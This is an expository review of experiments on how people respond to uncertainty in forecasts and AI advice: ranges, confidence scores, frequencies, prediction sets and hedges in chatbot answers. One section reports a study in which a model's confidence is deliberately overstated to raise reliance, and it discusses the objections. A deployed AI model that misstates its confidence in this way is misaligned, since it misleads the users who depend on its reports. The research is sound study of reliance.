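If people turn away from algorithms after seeing them make errors, giving a range might make them less likely to do so. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) suggested in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* that forecasts might seem more correct if the weather falls within a stated range. For example, a forecast of 35°F looks wrong if the temperature drops to 31°F, but that temperature is still within a forecast of 30 to 40°F.

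In three of the baseball studies, half of the participants first saw how the adviser's recent forecasts had turned out. In two of these studies, seeing this record made people 4 to 5 percentage points less likely to follow the advice, much as in the 2015 aversion experiments. In the other, it made them more likely to follow it, perhaps because they had no other guide to how many hits a baseball game usually has. Giving a range did not significantly change the effect of the record in any of the three, so there is no sign that it made people less likely to reject the advice after seeing the record.

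Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, addressed the question more directly by varying the size of the forecast errors. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiments in detail. Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of a virtual budget. Not salting was free unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $6,000 penalty. At the end, students received a real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above what they would have kept by salting every day.

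If the chance of freezing is *p*, leaving the roads unsalted costs *p* × $6,000 on average. This exceeds the $1,000 cost of salting when *p* is above one in six, so a manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is 17% or more.

Some students saw only the temperature forecast. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as the number of similar days out of 100 on which it would freeze. A final group saw the temperature forecast with a recommendation from a computerised aid that applied the 17% rule. The temperature forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half of the days and 6.5°F on the other half. The table covers the 150 students who had the more accurate forecasts first. It shows how much more their decisions cost per day, on average, than the best policy, and how much they trusted the forecasts on a five-point scale. The costs are calculated from the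 chance of freezing to exclude the effect of luck.

| What students saw | Extra cost, small errors | Extra cost, large errors | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage chance | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions, and larger forecast errors harmed those decisions less. They also distinguished better between days with a low and a high chance of freezing. In the accurate half, when the chance was below 17%, they salted 16% of the time, compared with 26% for students who didn't see it. When the chance was higher, they salted 77% of the time, compared with 70%. Gaertig and Simmons's participants could not distinguish between cases this way with a range of fixed width, whereas the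 chance of freezing varied from day to day and bore directly on the decision.

Some of the protection against large errors probably came from knowing the chance of freezing rather than from being more forgiving. The two halves used the same temperature forecasts, but larger errors made freezing more likely on most days, raising the chance from 25% to 36% on average. Students who saw the chance could see this increase. On a matched set of days when salting was right, their salting rate rose from 64% to 72% once the errors grew, while the other students' rate fell from 63% to 58%.

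The students still took too many risks. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw this probability salted less often than those who didn't. A 20% chance can seem too small to act on, even when acting is the better choice. A minority of students described the cut-off they had used for salting, which averaged 31% among those who saw percentages and 27 days out of 100 among those who saw frequencies.

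### Trust after large errors

The results for trust are less encouraging. Students who saw the chance of freezing trusted the forecasts more overall, but trust fell when the errors grew, and it did not fall significantly less among these students than among the others. They started with more trust, which is a more accurate description of the result than LeClerc's, which treats uncertainty estimates as a kind of insulation against distrust.

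Among the other 134 students, who had the inaccurate forecasts first, seeing the chance of freezing did not significantly improve decisions or trust, even after the forecasts became more accurate. Across all formats, students gave the accurate forecasts an average trust rating of 2.86 if they saw them first and 2.36 if they saw them after the inaccurate ones. An early run of large errors seems to have made students trust the forecasts less for some time, whether or not they knew the uncertainty.

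The computerised aid fell furthest short of its potential. Anyone who obeyed it every day would have followed the best policy, yet students who had it did not do significantly better than those with only the temperature. The 17% rule requires salting on many nights that do not freeze, so good advice often looked wrong the next morning. In a second experiment, which analysed 164 students, LeClerc explained to some how the aid calculated its recommendations and to others why following it would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation raised trust or lowered the expected cost of the students' decisions.

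A third experiment, with 170 students, gave some of them both the recommendation and the chance of freezing. These students did better than those given only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best, but no group saw the chance of freezing without the recommendation, so the chance alone may have produced the improvement.

These experiments used the chance of freezing, which a manager can compare directly with a cut-off. A range leaves her more to work out, but there is some evidence that it can help too. LeClerc reports that Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, who devised the salting game, found better decisions in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* even among people who saw only the forecast temperature, its usual margin of error and the chance that the actual temperature would fall within that margin.

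### Shaded bands and bundles of lines

A range on a chart may affect people differently from a range in a sentence. Leffrang and Müller, in *Should I Follow this Model?* (2021), asked 79 students to forecast how many hospital beds Covid-19 patients would occupy in different countries one, two and three weeks ahead. The students drew their forecasts on a chart of past numbers, saw a model's forecast, and could then revise their own. Each student saw three kinds of chart over the course of the experiment:

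- a single line for the model's forecast;
- the same line inside a shaded band for the 95% interval;
- the line among 20 others, each a possible future drawn at random from the model's predictions.

Leffrang and Müller expected students to follow the model more when they saw either display of uncertainty, and most when they saw the bundle of lines, because people often find examples easier to grasp than probabilities. The shaded band made no detectable difference. The bundle of lines made students follow the model less. Their final forecasts were typically about 45% further from the model's than when they saw the single line, though with so few students the data are consistent with anything from 12% to 86%.

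The researchers think students looked at the central line and ignored the band, whereas several lines showing possible futures made the uncertainty hard to miss. They acknowledge that the extra lines may simply have confused people. Leffrang and Müller cite research in which people mistook the ends of a temperature interval for the day's high and low. They also cite an experiment on predicting water pipe failures, in which intervals raised trust when the task was mentally easy and lowered it when the task was demanding.

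Whether the students were wrong to move away from the model's forecasts depends on how much large errors matter. The model's median error was 10.9 beds and theirs was 17.7, so in a typical case they would have done better to follow it. But the model made a few very large errors, and its mean error was slightly higher than theirs (33.2 versus 31.5). The students also had no reward for accuracy. Leffrang and Müller measured how closely students followed the model, but did not test whether the bundle of lines helped the students recognise forecasts that were badly wrong.

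### Wide ranges and narrow ones

Comparing forecasts with and without a range doesn't show whether people use the range's width. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) varied the width from one forecast to the next in two experiments on American house prices, with 80 participants in each. In the first experiment, participants estimated the prices of 12 houses from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical income in the area. After each estimate, they saw an AI's range, without a single best guess, and could revise their answer. For a $100,000 house, each end of the range was between $3,000 and $90,000 from the middle. The researchers calculated the weight of advice by treating the middle of the range as the advice.

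People moved less when the range was wider, as the formula for the best weight implies they should. The researchers had also set the middle of wider ranges further from the true price. At 40% uncertainty, the middle was off by about 30% of the price. Paying less attention to the middle of a wide range was therefore sensible in principle.

But much of the variation depended on whether the first estimate fell inside the range. For the narrowest ranges, the researchers' regression implies a weight of almost 0.9 when the first estimate was outside the range and about 0.3 when it was inside. As the range widened, the weight fell for estimates outside it but hardly changed for those inside. Wider ranges reduce movement both because people whose first estimates fall outside them move less and because more first estimates fall inside them.

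A range makes the weight of advice harder to interpret. Someone who guesses $90,000 and then sees a range of $80,000 to $120,000 may keep her answer and score 0, although her guess is consistent with the forecast. The range may also reassure her more than it should, because a wide range contains almost any reasonable guess, including many inaccurate ones. Holstein and colleagues point out the paradox that the less certain the AI's forecast is, the more often it seems to agree with the user's guess.

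The experiments do not show whether people ended up with better estimates. Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether reliance was appropriate, and every participant saw a range, so there was no comparison group without one. A participant could rightly rely more on forecasts with narrower ranges and still adjust their own estimates too far towards poor forecasts or not far enough towards good ones.

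### Naming the source of the uncertainty

Holstein and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people respond differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In the first experiment, half of the participants learned that the range reflected variability in house prices ("data uncertainty"), and half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge ("knowledge uncertainty"). The researchers gave participants a short tutorial on their term and excluded anyone who failed a test on it. Reliance seemed to fall somewhat faster as the range widened when the cause was a lack of knowledge, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

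In the second experiment, all participants learned about both kinds of uncertainty and saw one overall range for each of 16 apartments. Half of them also saw a separate rating for each kind, from very low to very high. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the separate ratings and 0.48 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who saw the ratings, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both kinds were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. When both were very high, at least half of the answers didn't move towards the AI at all. The two kinds reduced reliance by similar amounts, unlike in the first experiment, where there was a hint that people react more strongly to a lack of knowledge.

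When aleatoric uncertainty was high or very high, participants who saw the separate ratings rejected the advice outright more often than those who saw only the range. The result for epistemic uncertainty was similar but narrowly missed significance. Holstein and colleagues see this as a sign that participants evaluated the advice more critically, but the analysis was exploratory. Rejecting advice more often is also an improvement only if the rejected advice was worse than the person's own estimate.

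The task also gave participants little reason to care about the source. An AI's lack of knowledge matters most to someone who can supply what is missing, such as an estate agent who has sold similar houses. The participants were members of the public who saw the same four facts in both cases, so most had no special knowledge to add.

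## Classifications given with a confidence score

A range can surround a house price or an overnight low, but many decisions are between categories. A mole is cancerous or harmless, and an applicant will graduate or won't. The model then gives a label, and a designer can show its uncertainty in several ways:

- a percentage, such as "harmless, 72%";
- a frequency, such as "right in about 7 of 10 cases like this one";
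- a prediction set, which is a list of possible labels that grows longer when the model is less sure.

Someone who sees a forecast with a range can move her estimate part of the way towards it, but someone who sees a label usually has to keep her own answer or switch to the model's. If she and the model disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and she has to weigh the model's score against her own chance of being right.

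### Two early experiments

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, each time making their own prediction and then choosing whether to submit it or the model's. Half of the workers also read how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. The researchers spread the cases evenly across five levels of model confidence, from just over 50% to nearly 100%.

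Participants who weren't shown the confidence score switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who were shown it switched much more often than the first group when the model's confidence was above 80%, but no more often when it was lower. The same happened when participants had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the model's answer. The score influenced which advice people followed, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

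Zhang and colleagues think participants' errors overlapped too much with the model's. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%. When the model was confident, they already agreed with it most of the time, so the score could prevent few mistakes. When it was unsure, they were no more accurate than it was, so rejecting its advice didn't help. The researchers had tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most informative fact, from their version of the model, but this lowered the model's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%. The main comparison had 36 people on each side, so the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

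In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give people more room to improve on the AI. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 per group completed each task. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score got 89%. On the other two tasks, they also did better than people working alone and the AI alone.

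The experiment mainly tested explanations, such as highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI. Adding these to the confidence score did not raise accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and harmed them when it was wrong. The researchers also tried giving reasons for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall.

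The scores for the reviews did contain useful information, since the 25 reviews on which the AI was most confident included only one of its errors and the other 25 included seven. Someone who is right about 82% of the beer reviews in both halves could follow the AI on the more confident half and her own judgement on the rest. She would get 24 right in the first group and 20 or 21 in the second, or 89% overall, which is the average that participants achieved. But the experiment can't show that they used the scores this way, because every group that received the AI's answers also saw its confidence. The gain could have come from the answers alone.

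### Scores checked against the right answers

In the first of two preregistered experiments in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to classify individuals by income, credit risk or whether they would pass a course. Some participants had no help, some saw only a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture showing how likely it was to be right. All of them learned the correct answer after each of their 40 decisions.

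Showing people the prediction alone improved their accuracy substantially. Showing the uncertainty as well improved it a little more, although the evidence for this extra gain is weak (p = 0.049). When people saw the uncertainty, their confidence ratings also tracked more closely whether their answers were correct.

These participants had unusually good estimates. For each case, the researchers made 100 copies with slightly altered facts and ran the model on them to see how its probabilities varied. They then used the true answers to check the estimates and choose the best-performing version of the method. In ordinary use, the true answers are not yet known, and Marusich and colleagues say they designed the procedure only for experiments. Their result therefore indicates how much a very good score might help, and an ordinary score could help less.

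It is also unclear whether participants became more selective about when to follow the model. The model was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the task, so people could have improved just by following it more often. The researchers report overall accuracy without separating the cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the model's uncertainty did better than the model, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions.

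In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI system, which described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. On eight puzzles, which the researchers call calibrated, the system was highly confident when right and only slightly confident when wrong. On another seven, which they call miscalibrated, it was the other way round. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

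This is not strong evidence that calibration improves decisions, because each participant saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together, with nothing to distinguish them. Across these 15 puzzles, "highly confident" was almost as likely to accompany a wrong answer as "slightly confident" was. The experiment shows that people accepted advice labelled as confident and resisted advice labelled as doubtful, which helped when the label happened to fit. It doesn't compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one, and even a calibrated system would sometimes be wrong when highly confident.

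### Percentages, frequencies and coloured lights

People often reason better about frequencies ("7 out of 10") than about percentages. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether this applies to confidence scores. They showed 15 photographs of moles, three of them cancerous, to 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Participants classified each mole, saw the classification from an image classifier, ResNet-18, and answered again. They received no feedback. Their first answers were right 53% of the time, largely because they suspected cancer too often. After seeing the AI's classification, they were right 67% of the time. The AI alone was right in 12 of the 15 cases (80%).

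One group saw no confidence score. A second saw the classifier's original percentage, which tended to be too high. A third saw a percentage that the researchers had corrected to match the classifier's accuracy better, and a fourth saw the corrected score as a frequency. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who saw frequencies switched to its answer more often as its confidence rose. In the other three groups, switching was unrelated to confidence.

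Frequencies also seemed to stop people from becoming more confident in their mistakes. When the AI agreed with participants' wrong first answer and they kept it, those without a score became 13 points more confident on a scale of 0 to 100, while those who saw frequencies became 2.5 points less confident.

No format reduced overreliance, however. The table shows how often participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

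| What participants saw | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|
| No score | 8 of 18 cases |
| Original percentage | 12 of 24 |
| Corrected percentage | 14 of 23 |
| Corrected frequency | 12 of 21 |

These differences could easily be due to chance. They also depend on only three AI errors. In one, the classifier was 94% confident, before correction, that a cancerous mole was harmless. Before seeing this advice, 86% of participants had correctly called the mole cancerous. Participants who trusted high scores more than low ones would have been especially likely to switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

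The frequency display also differed from the percentages in its numbers, not only its wording. For a confidence of 72%, participants were told that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar moles harmless, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be harmless. The second number is 72% of the first. By the same method, a confidence of 90% would produce 90 and 81, and a confidence of 60% would produce 60 and 36. The second number falls much faster than the percentage, so low-confidence advice may simply have looked more doubtful in this format.

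Other studies give little reason to think frequencies are generally better. Zhang and colleagues used them successfully but didn't test percentages. In LeClerc's ice-road experiment, people made similar decisions with either format. Marusich and colleagues' second experiment tested four pictures of uncertainty on 600 people and found no difference in accuracy, although every group saw some form of uncertainty.

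In an exploratory analysis, Cao and colleagues found that participants who said they were more familiar with statistics were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Each extra point on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of switching. But the analysis combined right and wrong advice, so familiarity with statistics may have made people more willing to switch without helping them tell good advice from bad.

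Replacing numbers with simpler signals can help or mislead, depending on the case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to answer ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies. A mock AI system ranked the replies, and participants read that its first choice was right 80% of the time. Half saw a decimal score for each reply and half saw a traffic light.

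For two of the emails, the right reply was the AI's second choice. In one, the first and second choices scored 0.50 and 0.24, and the lights were yellow and red. The group with numbers did better, with 51 of 53 people answering correctly, compared with 43 of 51 in the group with lights. In the other, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. The group with lights did better on this email (45 of 51, compared with 35 of 53). The red light may have discouraged people from choosing the right answer, and the two yellow lights may have led them to compare the replies for themselves. That explanation rests on two emails, which also differed in other ways, and the experiment had no group without any indication of uncertainty.

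### Learning what a score means

Practice may help explain why participants in some experiments used scores and those in Cao's mostly didn't. Zhang, Bansal and Marusich and their colleagues all gave feedback after each decision, so participants could learn how often the AI was right at each level of confidence. Cao and colleagues withheld feedback to prevent learning.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how well people learn to interpret a confidence score that is systematically wrong. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by a simulated AI's claim about which colour was most common and its confidence in that claim. Participants said whether the AI was right, then immediately learned the answer. The colours were in fact equally common, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the score meant.

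The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores differed. In the standard group, it was usually right when its confidence was above 50% and wrong when it was below. The dividing line was about 75% in the overconfident group and about 25% in the underconfident group. In the fourth group, the scores were reversed, so low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

| Scores | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
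|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people did as well with overconfident or underconfident scores as with the standard ones. People had more trouble with reversed scores, and 44% of those who saw them were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

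Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the person's own belief that the AI is right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Someone who takes the scores at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Participants' estimated starting averages were about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A person with those values would think the AI had a 65% chance of being right when its stated confidence was 50%, and an 89% chance when it was 90%.

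After each trial, the person adjusts b and w in proportion to her surprise, the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and v. If the AI is wrong with 90% confidence, both b and w fall. If it is wrong with 10% confidence, b falls but w rises, because the low score was a useful warning. Someone facing reversed scores has to learn a negative w. The people who failed to learn ended with a w near zero, which means they had stopped believing the scores without realising they could use them in reverse.

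The experiment made learning unusually easy. The confidence scores separated right from wrong answers so clearly that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly, whereas real-world scores overlap much more. Participants also received immediate and complete feedback, which an admissions officer does not.

### Exaggerated confidence

If people give good advice too little weight, a designer could compensate by overstating the model's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They built a model of how people respond to advice and used it to decide how much to exaggerate. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, people's final answers were more accurate and more confident with the exaggerated scores than with well-calibrated ones.

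Overstating the model's confidence could make an officer more accurate. Suppose she is right about 60% of a certain kind of case and the model is right about 75%, but she switches to the model's answer only when its score is at least 85%. If the screen shows the accurate score of 75%, she keeps her own answers and is right 60% of the time. If it shows 90%, she switches and is right 75% of the time.

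A false statement led her to a better decision, but Fregosi and colleagues warn that this approach raises concerns about transparency and overreliance, especially where people remain accountable for the outcome. A colleague who is right about 80% of the same cases would see the same 90% and switch to worse advice. The false number could also mislead anyone who needs the actual probability, such as a manager deciding whether to salt the roads.

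The benefit may not last, either. Li and Steyvers's participants learned within 50 trials to discount an overconfident AI. If users learned to discount exaggerated scores in the same way, they would again give the advice too little weight, and the designer would have to exaggerate more. People who discovered the exaggeration might stop believing the scores altogether.

### Lists of possible answers

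When there are many possible labels, a model can give a prediction set, which lists the alternatives that a single label with a score leaves out. The usual way to build one, *conformal prediction*, uses past cases to set how unlikely a label must be before it is left out.

Suppose a model lists the species that a bird in a photograph might be, and its designer wants the list to include the right one at least 90% of the time. She runs the model on 99 photographs that it was not trained on and whose species she knows, and records the probability it gives to the correct species in each. She uses the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 15%, as the cut-off. For a new photograph, the list includes every species to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the new photographs resemble the 99, the list will contain the right species at least 90% of the time on average.

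For a clear photograph, the model might give robin a probability of 97%, and the list would contain only robin. For a blurred one, it might give four species probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the list would contain the first three. A longer list indicates that the model is less sure, and a birdwatcher can choose from the list using what she knows about the place and season.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial comparing lists of varying length with lists of a fixed length that were just as likely to contain the right answer. People were more accurate with the lists of varying length. A list that is always three items long, like a range of fixed width, can't show which cases are difficult. This comparison does not show that a list works better than a single label with a percentage.

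Another preregistered online experiment with photographs had less favourable results. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared conformal lists with the model's single best label and with lists of fixed length. For easy images, people were no more accurate with conformal lists than with the other displays, and were sometimes less accurate. Conformal lists, especially short ones, had some advantage for images unlike those the model had learned from.

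A list also leaves out information that a careful user would want. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. The list "robin or sparrow" could mean that the model gives robin 80% and sparrow 18%, or 50% and 48%. A birdwatcher who slightly favours sparrow should probably switch to robin in the first case and keep her answer in the second, but she sees the same list in both. The 90% guarantee isn't enough for her to decide, because it is an average over all photographs. Lists for clear photographs might contain the right species 98% of the time, and those for blurred ones only 75%.

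### Scores alongside other evidence

In most of these experiments, people had little information besides the case and the score. Users of current AI systems can often read an explanation or check the sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied fact-checking with the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with the model's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents it had based the verdict on. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

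Participants used the model's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at each certainty level, so the score could not help participants tell them apart. Participants still used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, probably because of the documents, which they said they had used in 68% of their decisions. They said they had used the certainty score in 31%. Adding a written account of why the model was uncertain did not detectably change how often they used right or wrong verdicts.

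The scores were also easy to misread. The researchers calculated certainty from the spread of the model's probabilities over the two answers, so a score was not the probability that the verdict was right. One screen gave the verdict "false" with 31% certainty, and a participant who read that as a probability would conclude that the claim was more likely true. Every participant saw a certainty score, so the experiment can't show whether having one was better than having none.

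People also treat agreement between sources as a sign of confidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate conclusions from each source. Seeing the separate conclusions made people more likely to follow the advice when the conclusions agreed, but made no difference when they conflicted. By design, the advice was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement did not make it more likely to be right.

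Telling people an AI's overall accuracy gives them a reason to rely on it but doesn't help them choose when to do so. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) told 27 people that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time on visual puzzles. Half of the advice came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and half from DCNet, a neural network. Participants got 37% of the answers right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answers. If the 76% figure was even roughly right for these puzzles, they would have done much better by adopting every AI answer. Like the share-price forecasters, they may not have known how poor their own answers were.

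Cohen and colleagues then compared scores with other kinds of help, using groups of 20 people and puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw DCNet's probabilities for every possible answer got 60.5% right, slightly more than those who saw only an answer or an explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants seem not to have used all the information in the probabilities. The researchers calculated that a simple rule would have got 69.5% right by accepting DCNet's answer whenever its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and keeping the participant's answer otherwise. They devised the rule after the experiment, though, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

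On law school questions, an explanation was much more useful than a score. Another 80 people answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on 60% of the questions the researchers had selected.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Final accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
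| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw the probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its right answers, so they ended up about as accurate as those who saw no score. They appear to have become more cautious in general, although with groups this small both changes could be due to chance. People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected more errors and rejected fewer right answers, and they were more accurate than the AI alone. This conflicts with Bansal and colleagues, who found no benefit from expert explanations on questions from the same test. Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations for their expert group. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have helped because people can check a detailed argument about a logic question. In *AI, Take the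 Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, the AI's influence also depended substantially on the quality of its explanation, and its confidence did little to predict whether people switched to its answer.

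## Doubt expressed in a language model's own words

Designers can display a classifier's confidence score, but chatbot users usually see only prose and must judge from it how likely the answer is to be right. This is difficult because a language model writes fluent, well-organised sentences whether or not the answer is correct. Hedges such as "I think" may not help much, because the model generates them in the same way as the rest of the text, and they may be no more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

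Language models do produce something closer to a confidence score. They write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Chatbots don't normally display these numbers.

### What readers infer from an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal probabilities with readers' estimates of whether the models were right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For the trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". 122 people read the questions, the answers and the models' explanations, and estimated the chance that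 each answer was right.

On the exam questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that a model's prose can leave out much of the information in its probabilities.

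In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. As one would hope, the 179 readers gave the lowest estimates to answers that began with "I am not sure". But they also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, even though the extra words did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

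Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than the probabilities they assign to their answers justify. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also generates its explanation after its answer, so the most likely continuation may be text that supports that answer.

The researchers used the ratings they already had to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the internal probability. They kept only the cases in which the explanation happened to sound unsure when the probability was low, somewhat sure when it was medium, and sure when it was high. In these cases, readers' estimates were much closer to the models' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

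However, readers' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Like Expert B, they could learn that an answer was doubtful but had no better answer to replace it with.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources, including the internet. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were right.

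One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. The hedges were in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI. The table gives the researchers' estimates for each group, with confidence in the AI's answers on a five-point scale.

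| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and confidence, and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on any of these three measures, so the experiment is weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". First-person hedges did make people less interested in using the system again than impersonal hedges did.

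People may have interpreted the two phrases differently. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The second group more often thought that the sources conflicted or that the question was inherently hard.

People who saw first-person hedges seem to have become more selective, rather than simply agreeing less with everything. The last two rows of the table show that they accepted wrong answers 52% of the time, compared with 67% in the group without hedges, and accepted right answers about as often. This analysis was exploratory, however, and Kim and colleagues couldn't calculate the two reliance ratios because they didn't ask people for a first answer before showing them the AI's.

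The researchers placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't have used them to tell which answers were wrong. In the group that saw first-person hedges, accuracy was almost the same on hedged answers (76%) as on unhedged ones (74%). This group also accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, a smaller share than in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing doubt in some answers may have made people more careful with all of them.

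The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. People without an AI searched for 93% of their answers and were the most accurate group. A hedge that carries no information about whether an answer is correct can still improve decisions if it leads people to consult a better source.

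How much hedging helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the figures in the table imply that their accuracy would be about 83% without hedges and 86% with first-person hedges. That is a gain of 3 points, compared with roughly 8 in the experiment. Hedging at random therefore helps less when the AI is usually right. A hedge that made people stop using such an AI altogether would do harm, because people without the AI would get only 77%.

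Hedges seem to prompt only a little extra checking in everyday use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from chatbot logs that users had shared. When an answer contained something that could be checked, users asked for support or disputed it in 29% of their replies. Both responses were more common after answers with uncertain language, and the association was slightly stronger for asking. But difficult questions may lead to both hedges and follow-up questions, and the logs don't record whether users checked the answers elsewhere.

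### Hedges in the right place

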